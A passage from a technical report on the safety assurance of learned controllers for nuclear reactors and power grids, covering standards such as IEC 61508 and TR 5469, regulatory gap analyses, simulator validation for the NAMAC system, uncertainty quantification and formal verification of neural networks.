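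Developers can fill part of the gap by linking each requirement to the training process. For the detector requirement, they could cite a penalty in the reward and a set of simulated runs with disagreeing detectors. These links show that the developers considered the requirement, but not that the trained controller meets it. A controller can learn to withdraw the rod despite the penalty whenever the reward for withdrawing it is larger.

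### Code review

TR 5469 separates the parts of an AI system that are the same for every use from the parts that are specific to one use. The general parts include the libraries that multiply and add, and reviewers can apply coding rules to them in the usual way. The specific part is the trained model, and TR 5469 calls applying the same measures to it "very difficult".

Developers also have to justify their tools. TR 5469 notes that certification is hard when they use commercial off-the-shelf software, though they can train a model with one tool and convert it for use with a certified one. The network in the example is small enough that an engineer could write its run-time program by hand and avoid most of the library code. Training would still need a large software package, and a fault in that package could alter the weights without leaving a trace in the program that reviewers read.

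Limits on program size need a new measure too. TR 5469 suggests counting a network's nodes, connections or layers instead of its lines of code. Such a limit would favour small networks, which are also easier to analyse.

### Structural test coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. IEC 61508 lists several grades, including statement coverage, which means every instruction has run at least once, and branch coverage, which means every decision has gone each way. The most demanding grade, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In ordinary software, a low score means the tests have left some of the code unexercised.

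A tester learns almost nothing about a neural network from a high coverage score. The example network's program is a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative values with zero. A single input runs every instruction, and it normally makes some units positive and others negative, so the one decision in the loop goes both ways. The tester can therefore reach full statement and branch coverage after seeing the controller's response to only one plant state.

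The variety in the controller's behavior comes from its weights. Each unit in the first layer is either on or off for a given input, and which ones are on affects how the controller responds. With ten inputs and 64 units, that layer alone can have up to about 184 billion on-off combinations. TR 5469 warns that testers may struggle to cover the range of inputs adequately, even where they can apply code-coverage measures. Owners need a measure of test completeness based on plant states instead of lines of code.

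### Deterministic behaviour

A frozen network does much better here. It always gives the same output for the same inputs, provided the hardware and software do the arithmetic the same way. The example network does 4,800 multiplications every cycle, whatever the state of the plant, so engineers can calculate its longest running time. It also needs a fixed amount of memory. TR 5469 treats the standard's measures for guaranteed cycle times and fixed resource allocation as applicable to AI.

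The report also marks "stateless" design, in which a program keeps no memory of earlier cycles, as inappropriate for AI. This is too sweeping, because a simple network like the example keeps no such memory, although some other kinds do.

Training a controller is much less repeatable than compiling code. Compiling the same source code with the same tools should give the same program, but a second training run with different random starting weights gives a different controller. The owner therefore has to archive the exact weights as well as the training procedure. A controller that keeps learning in service can also come to respond differently to the same inputs.

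Even a frozen network satisfies only part of IEC 60880, which aims for software that reviewers can understand as well as repeat.

### Standards written for AI

Owners can sort these gaps using TR 5469, which grades each use of AI from A to D by its connection to a safety function. At level A the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B developers use it only to build that system. Level C AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, while level D AI is separated well enough to have no effect. The report's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, which describes the load-following controller almost exactly.

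The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for class I. For class II, developers can fill the gaps in those standards with additional methods, while for class III no known methods reduce the risk enough. The libraries behind the controller can be class I. The network itself is class II only if its developers can name the properties it needs and find a method to establish each one. At levels A to C, the report's example scheme allows learning only during development, so it doesn't allow a load-following controller at those levels to keep learning in service.

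In an example about a warehouse robot, TR 5469 lists questions for developers to answer about checking a network: what counts as a correct output, over what range of inputs, and when checking is complete. The report leaves the developers and their assessor to decide how much evidence is needed. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical uses.

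TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. The TS 22440 series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to set requirements in Part 1. It entered ISO/IEC's work programme in May 2024. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of voting on it on 11 April 2026. Owners can use the drafts to see what the requirements are likely to be, but they can't yet claim compliance with a finished specification. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers using conventional safety functions to protect a system that uses AI, which is the arrangement the load-following controller needs.

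Nuclear standards are at an earlier stage. IEC subcommittee 45A, which writes the international standards for nuclear instrumentation and control, published a technical report on AI, *Nuclear facilities* (2023). The report gives example levels of autonomy, adapted from a scale for self-driving vehicles, and proposes a structure for future AI standards. It contains no acceptance criteria for a controller.

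The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further in describing what could replace the missing code evidence, in an approach it calls learning assurance. Developers set requirements for the data and check the data against them, then control and verify the training process. They test the trained model, then test it again on the hardware that will run it, in case converting it for that hardware has changed its behaviour. An owner could follow the same steps for a reactor controller, and reviewers could inspect the records from each stage.

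EASA divides AI into three levels, according to NTNU (2024), a Norwegian university's slides on AI and functional safety. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works in a team with one, and level 3 is more autonomous. EASA's 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2 and excludes models that learn in service. An unattended reactor controller would be at level 3, so aviation offers a useful method but no precedent for approving one.

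### The 2024 US gap assessment

The NRC began examining its rules for gaps in June 2023. The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Texas prepared the assessment, and the NRC published it in October 2024. It covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. SwRI started with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. For each guide, the analysts considered whether AI could be used within its scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it adequately explained how to evaluate AI. They then looked for conflicts in the regulations.

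They found potential gaps in 71 guides, fewer than one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories.

| Category | Potential gap | Relevance to the load-following controller |
|---|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person acts | Who changes the power, and who takes over |
| Special computations | Too little guidance on judging calculations made with AI | Any learned estimate that the controller uses as an input |
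| Initial testing | Test programmes may omit AI | Whether the start-up tests include the controller |
| Habitability | Guides protect people in a control room | What needs protection if nobody is there |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do the checks | Who checks the detectors |
| Safety-related software | Existing guides are adequate but may need additions | Applies if the controller becomes safety-related |
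| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals | Little |
| Training and human factors | Operators' jobs may change | When staff must take control, and what they need to know |

Periodic testing was the largest category. It is closely related to implied manual actions because both arise from guides that mention operators or technicians without considering whether anything else could do the work. For example, a guide might describe an operator comparing the power detectors with a separate calculation of the reactor's heat output. The guide may require only the comparison, or it may also depend on the operator noticing that both figures look wrong. If software takes over, the owner has to work out which is the case and replace whatever else the operator contributed.

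SwRI found that most regulations require an action without specifying that a human must perform it. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (Nextgov, February 2025) quotes an NRC data scientist as saying the gap analysis found the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence". But regulations on modelling emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of metal require physics-based models, so a purely data-driven model would not comply.

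For unattended operation, the staffing rules are a bigger obstacle. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* recounts that, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the agency adopted a 1983 rule requiring a minimum number of licensed operators on shift at all times. A companion rule requires one of them to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, so a plant under these rules cannot leave its control room empty. Under the NRC staff's newer guidance for Part 53, staffing levels should instead suit the plant's design, the way it operates and its operators' workload.

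The habitability guides describe how to keep a control room fit for people during normal operation and accidents, with low radiation, clean air and enough oxygen. SwRI noted that the same measures generally also protect critical equipment, and suggested that the guidance could concentrate on the equipment under autonomous operation. The owner still can't simply delete the human limits. A computer doesn't need oxygen, but heat, moisture or smoke can disable it, and radiation can corrupt its memory. An unstaffed room also has nobody in it to notice the smell of burning insulation. If the plan relies on staff returning to the room or taking over from another site, their route or workplace must stay habitable.

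SwRI thought new guides on shared problems might be more practical than adding statements about AI to each existing guide, according to *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, an NRC presentation (Dennis, 2025). SwRI recommended guidance on data quality, testing that covers rare events, fail-safe design, and documenting AI calculations. It also suggested studying other federal agencies' work and running a pilot programme. The presentation also reports that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily address the gaps. NRC staff then considered several forms for new guidance.

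The assessment is good evidence that few US nuclear rules prohibit AI as such, but much weaker evidence that an owner could get a learned controller approved. A guide can permit a technology without explaining how to show that it is safe. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) gave the British regulator, ONR, similar advice. It judged the UK's safety principles strong but found that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation and additional reasoning to apply meaningfully to machine learning.

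### Grid controllers under European law

The EU's AI Act is a law, so it applies whether or not an owner adopts any technical standard. It classes AI as high-risk if its intended use is as a safety component in managing and operating critical infrastructure, including electricity supply. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A voltage controller that could black out a region appears to meet the second condition.

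The Act's introductory text makes the answer less certain. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres. Under that description, a voltage controller that the grid needs to run might not count as a safety component, even though its failure could do more damage than a faulty alarm. Introductory text can guide a court but can't override the definition, so an owner would be unwise to rely on it to argue that such a controller isn't a safety component.

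The Act requires a high-risk system to have risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. People must also be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The form of oversight can depend on the risk and the system's autonomy, so the Act doesn't clearly require someone to watch every action. But an owner who leaves a voltage controller unattended would have to explain how a distant operator could notice a problem and intervene in time. For critical infrastructure, the provider can assess its own compliance without an outside certification body.

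Under the original Act, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the category that includes critical infrastructure. An owner planning a project should check the amended law to see which date applies.

### Grid controllers under North American standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, generally meaning equipment at 100 kilovolts or more. They would cover a voltage controller for a main transmission network, but usually not one for a few streets. Many of the standards specify a result but not a method. For example, one on balancing supply and demand allows an area to stay outside its permitted range for no more than 30 minutes at a time. A learned controller can meet such a limit as well as any other, but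 the standard measures performance after the fact and provides no advance evidence that the controller will cope with a rare disturbance.

Like the nuclear rules, other NERC standards are written for control rooms with people in them. Organisations that run the transmission grid must staff their real-time operating positions with certified system operators. An owner may automate a voltage adjustment, but a certified operator must still be on duty in the control room.

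NERC's cybersecurity standards come closest to regulating the software itself. *AI in the Control Room*, an article by the training company HSI, observes that the standards were not written with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. It suggests that utilities decide who approves a model, how to check its accuracy against the physics of the grid, and how to track its updates. The standards already require owners to record the software on important control computers and authorise changes to it, and an owner could reasonably treat new weights as such a change. But the checks that follow are for weakened security, so a retrained network could pass them all and still control voltage badly.

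NERC has studied the subject but has not yet filled this gap. The American Public Power Association describes a NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, and a briefing by the International Society of Automation (2025) proposes "bright-line criteria" to inform regulation of AI in critical infrastructure. Neither document gives a grid owner binding rules, comparable to those in IEC 61508, for developing control software. The owner of a learned transmission controller therefore has to decide for itself which development standard to follow, and will then find the same gaps in tracing, code review and test coverage as the owner of a reactor.

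## Checking the training data and the simulator

Whichever development standard an owner follows, the evidence for a learned controller starts with its training data. If the controller has to cope with accidents, most of those data come from a simulator, because reactor accidents are rare and nobody will cause them deliberately to collect data. Besides its claims about the controller, the safety case therefore needs a claim that the simulator behaves enough like the plant in the conditions that matter and for the quantities the controller uses.

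Wang, Lin and Dinh (2024), in *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system*, describe a five-element process for supporting such a claim, adapted from one that nuclear engineers use for accident-analysis software:

1. Set requirements, including the plant quantities that each network must estimate.
2. Build a knowledge base. Developers define the conditions to cover, generate data for them, and check the simulator against experiments.
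3. Train the networks and connect them.
4. Assess each network's uncertainty and its coverage of the conditions, then assess the whole system.
5. Decide whether the result is adequate.

Their example is the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), the set of digital twins described earlier. It only advises an operator, but an unattended controller built the same way would depend just as heavily on simulated data.

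### NAMAC and its training data

Lin and colleagues designed NAMAC for the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled test reactor that belonged to Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. In their scenario, one of the two main coolant pumps slows to half speed over 50 seconds, and the operator can respond by speeding up the other. Its four digital twins work as follows:

- **Diagnosis.** A small neural network takes the sodium temperature at three places, two below the core and one above it, and estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel.
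- **Strategy inventory.** This twin lists possible responses, each combining a final speed for the second pump with a fuel temperature at which to start speeding it up. It samples the options evenly and involves no learning. Lin and colleagues considered reinforcement learning here but judged that they had too little data to trust the result.
- **Prognosis.** A second small network predicts the highest fuel temperature that would follow from each response during a run of 200 seconds.
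- **Strategy assessment.** The last twin subtracts each prediction from a safety limit and recommends the response with the largest margin.

All the training data came from GOTHIC, a program that engineers use to calculate flows and temperatures when they design and license plants. The developers combined 32 final pump speeds with 32 starting temperatures to get 1,024 simulated runs. Each run has 2,000 time steps, so the database holds about two million data points. Every run contains the same pump failure, and only the response differs. The data therefore don't show what would happen if the pump slowed faster.

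In the demonstration, the simulated fuel reached 698.8°C without intervention, above the 685°C limit that the developers had chosen for the exercise. NAMAC recommended raising the second pump to 150 per cent of its normal speed at once. It predicted a peak of 664.1°C, and the simulated plant reached 655.5°C.

NAMAC's predicted margin was 20.9°C, but the developers were prepared to accept networks with a typical error of up to 30°C, so a network could pass with an error larger than the margin. In training, the typical error was only 1.4°C for the diagnosis network and 0.5°C for the prognosis network, although the diagnosis was off by as much as 13°C during the demonstration. For a real plant, developers would need to derive the acceptable error from the margin.

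### What the reactor tests can confirm

EBR-II is a good choice for this work because Argonne ran two severe tests on it. *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests* (Sumner and Wei, 2012) describes both for people who want to check their simulators. In each test, the reactor was at full power when operators switched off both main coolant pumps and the pump in the loop that carries heat towards the steam plant. In SHRT-17, in June 1984, the control rods went in at the same moment, and natural circulation of the sodium cooled the core. In SHRT-45R, in April 1986, engineers had disabled the protection system so that it could not scram the reactor. Temperatures rose for a while and the reactor's materials expanded, which helped shut down the chain reaction.

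Instruments recorded temperatures and flows around the coolant circuit and inside two specially equipped assemblies in the core. *Benchmark of GOTHIC to EBR-II SHRT-17 and SHRT-45R Tests* (Lane, Link and colleagues, 2020) reports that GOTHIC agreed well with these measurements in both size and trend. Wang and colleagues accept that GOTHIC reproduced the steady conditions and the general course of the tests, but point out that it missed some temperature peaks. This matters a good deal for a system meant to keep a peak temperature below a limit.

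The disagreement is partly about what counts as a good match. Lane and colleagues found that the differences were within the bounds of measurement uncertainty and of the assumptions they had to make, particularly about sodium leaking past its intended route, which the tests did not characterise well. A modeller who has seen the measurements can often improve the fit by adjusting such an assumption, but a fit obtained this way is weak evidence about the next accident.

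Blind validation avoids the problem. *EBR-II Passive Safety Demonstration Tests Benchmark Analyses* (Briggs, Del Nevo and colleagues, 2017) describes an international project in which 19 organisations simulated both tests without access to the recorded data. Once everyone had finished, in February 2014, they received the data and began a second round. An owner can put much more weight on the first round of such an exercise than on the second.

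The most serious gap concerns peak fuel temperature. NAMAC diagnoses and predicts this temperature and ranks every action by it, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody compared GOTHIC's value with an experimental one. Sumner and Wei list it among the values that participants should calculate, but their list also includes some quantities that the tests never measured, so that participants can compare programs.

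Good agreement on coolant temperatures does not close the gap. In steady operation,

fuel centre temperature = coolant temperature + heat flow × thermal resistance

where the resistance is that of the fuel and the metal around it. Suppose the centre of the fuel is 200°C hotter than the coolant and the simulator's resistance is 10 per cent too low. The simulated coolant temperature is still right, because the same heat reaches the sodium either way, but the simulated fuel is 20°C too cool. That error would use up nearly all of NAMAC's margin. Wang and colleagues suggest that a better estimate may require a more detailed model of the fuel.

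The tests also differ from NAMAC's accident. Both tests began with the loss of every main pump, whereas in NAMAC's accident one pump slows while the other speeds up to 150 per cent. A simulator that is accurate for natural circulation can still be wrong about two mismatched pumps pushing sodium into the same core.

The load-following controller's simulator is easier to check because the controller regulates power, which every plant measures continuously. Its owner can compare the simulator with years of ordinary records, although those records would still contain few faults.

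### Grading the simulation

*Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007) sets out a framework that engineers can use to organise judgements like these. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano developed it at Sandia National Laboratories, which uses it mainly for nuclear weapons simulations. Assessors grade a simulation effort on six elements, each from level 0 to level 3. At level 0 the work rests on individual judgement, and at level 3 independent reviewers have formally assessed almost all of it. Level 3 suits dangerous systems, such as an unattended controller trained in a simulator, where the decision depends mainly on simulation instead of full-scale tests.

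Wang and colleagues applied a version of the model to NAMAC's training data, using grades of high, medium and low instead of the numbered levels.

| Element | What the assessor examines | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | How much of the plant's real layout the simulation includes | Medium | It captures the main behaviour but simplifies the fuel |
| Physics | Whether the equations still hold in the conditions of interest | Medium | Some formulas fitted to experiments may not hold in accidents |
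| Code verification | Whether the program solves its equations correctly | None | Wang and colleagues assumed that it does |
| Solution verification | Numerical errors, and mistakes by the people running the program | None | Covered by the same assumption |
| Model validation | Agreement with relevant experiments | Low | No check of peak fuel temperature, and tests that cover only some of the conditions |
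| Uncertainty and sensitivity | How far the results could be off, and which inputs matter most | Low | The developers treated GOTHIC's results as exact |

The assumption about verification is reasonable for the program, which has a long record in the industry. It is harder to defend for solution verification, because a user can set up a model of EBR-II wrongly even if the program contains no errors. Each simplification of the model also needs its own check. Lin and colleagues used a simplified model with five flow channels, which they checked against a fuller model and judged consistent enough for a proof of concept.

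A grade describes how thoroughly people have examined a simulation. Oberkampf and colleagues deliberately left out whether the simulation is accurate enough, because that depends on the decision at hand. A simulator might therefore get a high grade for a thorough validation that shows it is far too inaccurate to use. The grades also depend on who gives them. *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, by Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, describes the maturity model as an expert elicitation tool, meaning a structured way to collect specialists' opinions. In NAMAC's case, the graders included two of its developers.

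Oberkampf and colleagues advise against merging the grades into one score, and ask anyone who must to keep the lowest and highest grades next to the average. This matters here because two medium grades can't make up for a fuel temperature that nobody has checked. Wang and colleagues, however, then combine their grades with other evidence into a numerical trust score.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

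Developers have to estimate the uncertainty of the simulator and, separately, of the network trained on it. For the simulator, they can vary the inputs they are unsure of, such as leakage and heat transfer, and see how much the predicted fuel temperature changes. For the network, *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods and explains where the uncertainty comes from.

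Some of the uncertainty comes from noise and is called aleatory. If a thermometer's readings scatter by two degrees, collecting more of them won't reduce the scatter. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as developers collect relevant data. NAMAC's uncertainty about faster pump failures is epistemic, so more simulated runs would reduce it. An owner can deal with noise by allowing a margin or buying better sensors, and with lack of knowledge by gathering data or narrowing the operating envelope.

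An ensemble is several networks that developers train on the same data from different random starting weights. Each one predicts a value and the noise around it. The combined uncertainty is

total variance = average of the networks' noise variances + variance of their predictions

Suppose three networks predict 650, 660 and 670°C, each with a noise of 5°C. The noise term is 25 and the disagreement term is about 67, so the total is 92, or roughly 10°C either side of 660. Most of the total comes from lack of knowledge. However, networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and their agreement then makes the prediction look more certain than it is.

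Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. The program makes many predictions, each time switching off a different random selection of the network's units. The spread of the predictions serves as the estimate of uncertainty. This estimate depends partly on the fraction of units the developer chooses to switch off, which has nothing to do with the reactor.

A Gaussian process is a different type of model, which assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs. The developer chooses a formula for how quickly the similarity between outputs fades as the inputs get farther apart. Each prediction comes with a variance, which is small near the training points and grows with distance from them.

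Conformal prediction can be added to any of these models. The developer sets aside n cases that played no part in training, records the size of the model's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a chosen miss rate α, the developer takes the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and calls it q. Then

probability that the true value lies within prediction ± q ≥ 1 − α

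With 99 cases and a miss rate of 5 per cent, q is the 95th smallest error. The result holds for any model and any pattern of errors, provided the new case and the set-aside cases are exchangeable, meaning their order does not affect the statistics. In practice, the new case has to come from the same mix of situations as the old ones.

Wu and colleagues tried the methods on 1,000 points from a function they had made up, so they knew the true uncertainty. The noise was ten times greater in the middle of the range than at the ends.

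| Method | What it guarantees | Result on the known function |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Nothing | Close to the true uncertainty throughout |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Nothing | Nearly the same width everywhere |
| Gaussian process | Correct intervals if its assumptions about similarity and noise are right | Nearly the same width everywhere, because this version assumed even noise |
| Basic conformal prediction | The stated coverage on average, for exchangeable cases | The same width everywhere |
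| Conformal prediction scaled by a second model of the local error | The same guarantee | Close to the true uncertainty with the best choice of second model |

They also used measurements of neutron levels along fuel assemblies in SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. On the same data, the ensemble gave the narrowest 95 per cent intervals and dropout gave the widest. An owner who quotes such an interval in a safety case therefore has to show how often it contained the right answer on new data.

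Conformal prediction has the strongest guarantee, but that guarantee holds only on average across all cases. Intervals with 95 per cent coverage could miss the true value in every severe case if severe cases make up less than 5 per cent of the mix. Very high coverage also takes a lot of data. A miss rate of one in 10,000, like the target set earlier for a protection system, needs at least 9,999 set-aside cases, each from a separate run, as in failure-free testing. As of 2025, Wu and colleagues knew of no use of the method in nuclear engineering.

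### Measuring coverage

An uncertainty estimate is least reliable where there are no data nearby, so developers also have to measure which conditions the data cover. The simplest check is to compare the range of conditions in the training data with the range the controller could encounter in operation. Lin and colleagues tested NAMAC, with its run-time check switched off, on pumps that slowed faster than the one in its training data. It wrongly predicted a safe outcome in a significant share of cases.

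Training the networks to fit the data more closely did not help. When the developers trained the diagnosis network to a very small training error, its typical error in unfamiliar conditions exceeded 30°C, but it stayed below that when they stopped earlier. The prognosis network's typical error in unfamiliar conditions exceeded 30°C no matter when they stopped training.

A range check also misses gaps inside the range. The load-following controller's data might include powers from 50 to 100 per cent and coolant flows from 60 to 100 per cent, but no run that combines full power with low flow. Both values would pass the check separately, although their combination is new to the controller and dangerous. Comparing whole distributions is a better test. Lin and colleagues divided the conditions into small regions and calculated

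difference = sum over all regions of P × log(P/D) + D × log(D/P)

where P and D are the shares of the training and test data in each region. The result is zero when the two sets match and grows as they diverge. It had a correlation of about 0.4 with the diagnosis network's error. They call this strong, but a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in error, so the measure works as a warning and not as a prediction of how wrong the network will be.

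Wang and colleagues describe a later method that estimates the network's epistemic uncertainty and counts a state as covered only if that uncertainty is below a threshold. In their evaluation, about 99 per cent of the states that passed really were covered. NAMAC can apply the same check while it is running.

### Errors shared by the training and test simulators

All these checks compare a network with simulated data. The error that matters to the plant has another part:

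network − plant = (network − simulator) + (simulator − plant)

Lin and colleagues used GOTHIC both to generate the training data and to stand in for the reactor during tests. This was a sensible way to isolate the networks' errors, as they intended, but it meant that the tests measured only those errors. Any error in GOTHIC was in both the training data and the simulated reactor, so it cancelled out of the comparison.

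In the demonstration, the simulated fuel peaked at 655.5°C and the test counted as a success. If GOTHIC underestimates the fuel temperature by 35°C, the real fuel would have reached 690.5°C, which is above the limit. More test runs, an ensemble or conformal prediction would not reveal the error, because every set-aside case would contain it too. NAMAC's run-time check on fuel temperature could also miss it, because it compares the estimates of two networks that both learned from GOTHIC.

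Reinforcement learning can make such errors worse by strengthening actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong. If simulated power settles faster than real power, the load-following controller may learn to move the rod more sharply than the real reactor can tolerate. Grid simulators have similar weaknesses because how much a region's demand falls when the voltage dips depends on what customers have plugged in, which the grid's owner can only estimate.

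A partial remedy is to test the controller on a simulator that was not used to train it. One candidate is SASSYS, which Lin and colleagues compared with their GOTHIC model in three simulated events, finding reasonable agreement. Another is Pronghorn-SC, at least for flow within the fuel assemblies. According to *Validation of Pronghorn's subchannel code using EBR-II shutdown heat removal tests*, Pronghorn-SC was developed at Idaho National Laboratory and validated against the same two tests as GOTHIC.

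If two simulators disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because they may share assumptions. Sumner and Wei supply dimensions, material properties and estimated leakage rates for EBR-II, so two teams working from their specification could build the same wrong leakage rate into different simulators. Developers can vary such values between training runs so that the controller cannot depend on any one of them. This helps only if the real value lies within the range they try, and it does not correct for physics the simulator leaves out.

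Only measurements from the plant can reveal the second term directly. For peak fuel temperature, this may require instruments inside the fuel. An owner who can't install them could base the claim on a quantity the plant measures, such as the temperature of the coolant leaving the core, and set the limit on that quantity low enough to allow for the largest plausible temperature difference between coolant and fuel.

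## Proving properties of the trained network

Testing leaves some inputs untried, however many runs developers do. For some questions, formal verification can cover every input in a stated range. It treats the frozen network as a long but fixed formula, so engineers can prove facts about its output without knowing what any single weight means.

### Properties, ranges and counterexamples

An engineer who wants a proof supplies the trained network, a range for each input, and a property that the output must have throughout that range. In the notation of *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the claim is

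for every input x in the range X, the property ψ holds for f(x)

where f is the network. The program that checks the claim, called a verifier, usually searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the range for which the property fails. If the verifier shows that there are none, the engineer has a proof. If it finds one, anyone can run the network on that input and see the failure. It may also run out of time and leave the question open.

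The requirement not to withdraw the rod while the power detectors disagree by more than two per cent is easy to put in this form. The range is every set of readings in the operating envelope where detector A reads at least two points above detector B, and the property is that the controller doesn't command an outward movement. A second run covers the cases where B reads higher. A proof would partly fill the tracing gap described earlier, because it would link a requirement to the finished network, though not to particular weights.

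The limit of 105 per cent power is harder to prove, because power isn't an output of the network. It depends on how the reactor responds to the network's outputs, so a proof also needs a model of the plant.

### A controller with two units

Suppose a tiny controller has two inputs, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The error e is how far the power is below the set point, and r is how fast the power is rising. The controller sets the rod's withdrawal speed, in millimetres per second, to

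u = ReLU(e + r) + ReLU(e − r)

where ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function that replaces negative values with zero. The engineer wants to prove that u never exceeds 3.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The sum e + r lies between −2 and 2, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of the second unit, so u is at most 4. This bound neither proves that u stays within a limit of 3 nor gives a counterexample. It is loose because the calculation allows r to be 1 in one unit and −1 in the other, when r must have the same value in both.

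Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the range and bounding each part separately. If r is between 0 and 1, the first unit's output is at most 2 and the second's is at most 1, so u is at most 3. If r is between −1 and 0, the two units' bounds swap and u is again at most 3. The two halves cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Proving a stricter limit takes more slices. A slice of r with width w gives a bound of 2 + w, so proving a limit of 2.5 takes four slices and proving 2.1 takes twenty. The true maximum is 2, which the controller reaches whenever e is 1, but no number of slices would prove a limit of exactly 2. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of ten inputs into twenty slices would create about ten trillion boxes.

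Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, describe a family of methods called CROWN, which carries straight-line formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1. Using this line for both units gives

u ≤ (e + r)/2 + 1 + (e − r)/2 + 1 = e + 2

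The r terms cancel and e is at most 1, so u is at most 3, which proves the limit without any splitting. A refinement called α-CROWN tightens the bound by adjusting the slopes of the lines. β-CROWN adds branch and bound, splitting on whether a unit is on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero).

Once the on-off state of every unit is fixed, the network is an ordinary linear formula, which makes an exact answer possible:

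| Units that are on | u | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2e | 2 |
| First only | e + r | 2 |
| Second only | e − r | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Mixed-integer programming gives this search to a general-purpose optimiser. Each unit gets a variable b, which is 0 for off and 1 for on. If the unit's input z lies between −2 and 2, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ 2b,  y ≤ z + 2(1 − b)

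Setting b to 0 forces y to 0, and setting it to 1 forces y to equal z. The optimiser then searches for the largest possible u. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers use logic for the same task. They assume that certain units are on or off, check whether a violation is still possible, and record each contradiction so that they don't explore it again.

A network with 128 units has up to 2¹²⁸ on-off patterns, a number with 39 digits. Good bounds can shrink the search by showing that some units never switch within the range. But according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, which means no known method is fast in every case.

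### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 main sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. The best tools have converged on combining linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next round for July 2026 in Lisbon.

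One long-standing set of problems uses 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 units each, which take five measurements and advise a pilot which way to turn. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some properties took days to check, and other checks never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds per property.

Networks with more than a few million units are still difficult to verify, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Some developers are trying to spread the work over several processors. Others accept a probabilistic guarantee, which the tool NNV can provide for large networks by using conformal prediction. Neither approach should be necessary for a controller with 128 units if the property concerns a single pass through the network.

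### Results for power grids

The best-documented energy examples come from power grids. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, used mixed-integer programming to check neural networks that classify a grid's operating state as safe or unsafe. For most of their networks, a state was safe if the grid stayed within its limits after losing any one line on a list. They measured a grid's size by its number of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

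They found that the time needed to verify a network depended heavily on how many of its weights were zero. On a 9-bus grid, they pruned the network by setting 80 per cent of its weights to zero, then retrained the rest. Accuracy fell from 98.3 to 97.8 per cent, but the time needed to find the region around zero output and demand where the network classifies every point as safe fell from 473 seconds to 2.1. On a 162-bus grid, the solver had not solved the problem for the full network after 50 minutes, but solved it for the pruned network in 22 seconds.

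A verifier also checks inputs that can't occur, unless someone rules them out. On the 162-bus grid, the pruned network classified every state as unsafe as long as no generator or wind farm exceeded 59.4 per cent of its range. When Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis required supply to match demand, this figure rose to 65.2 per cent, close to the true value of 66.2. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) shows how to convert such grid equations into the form that modern verifiers accept.

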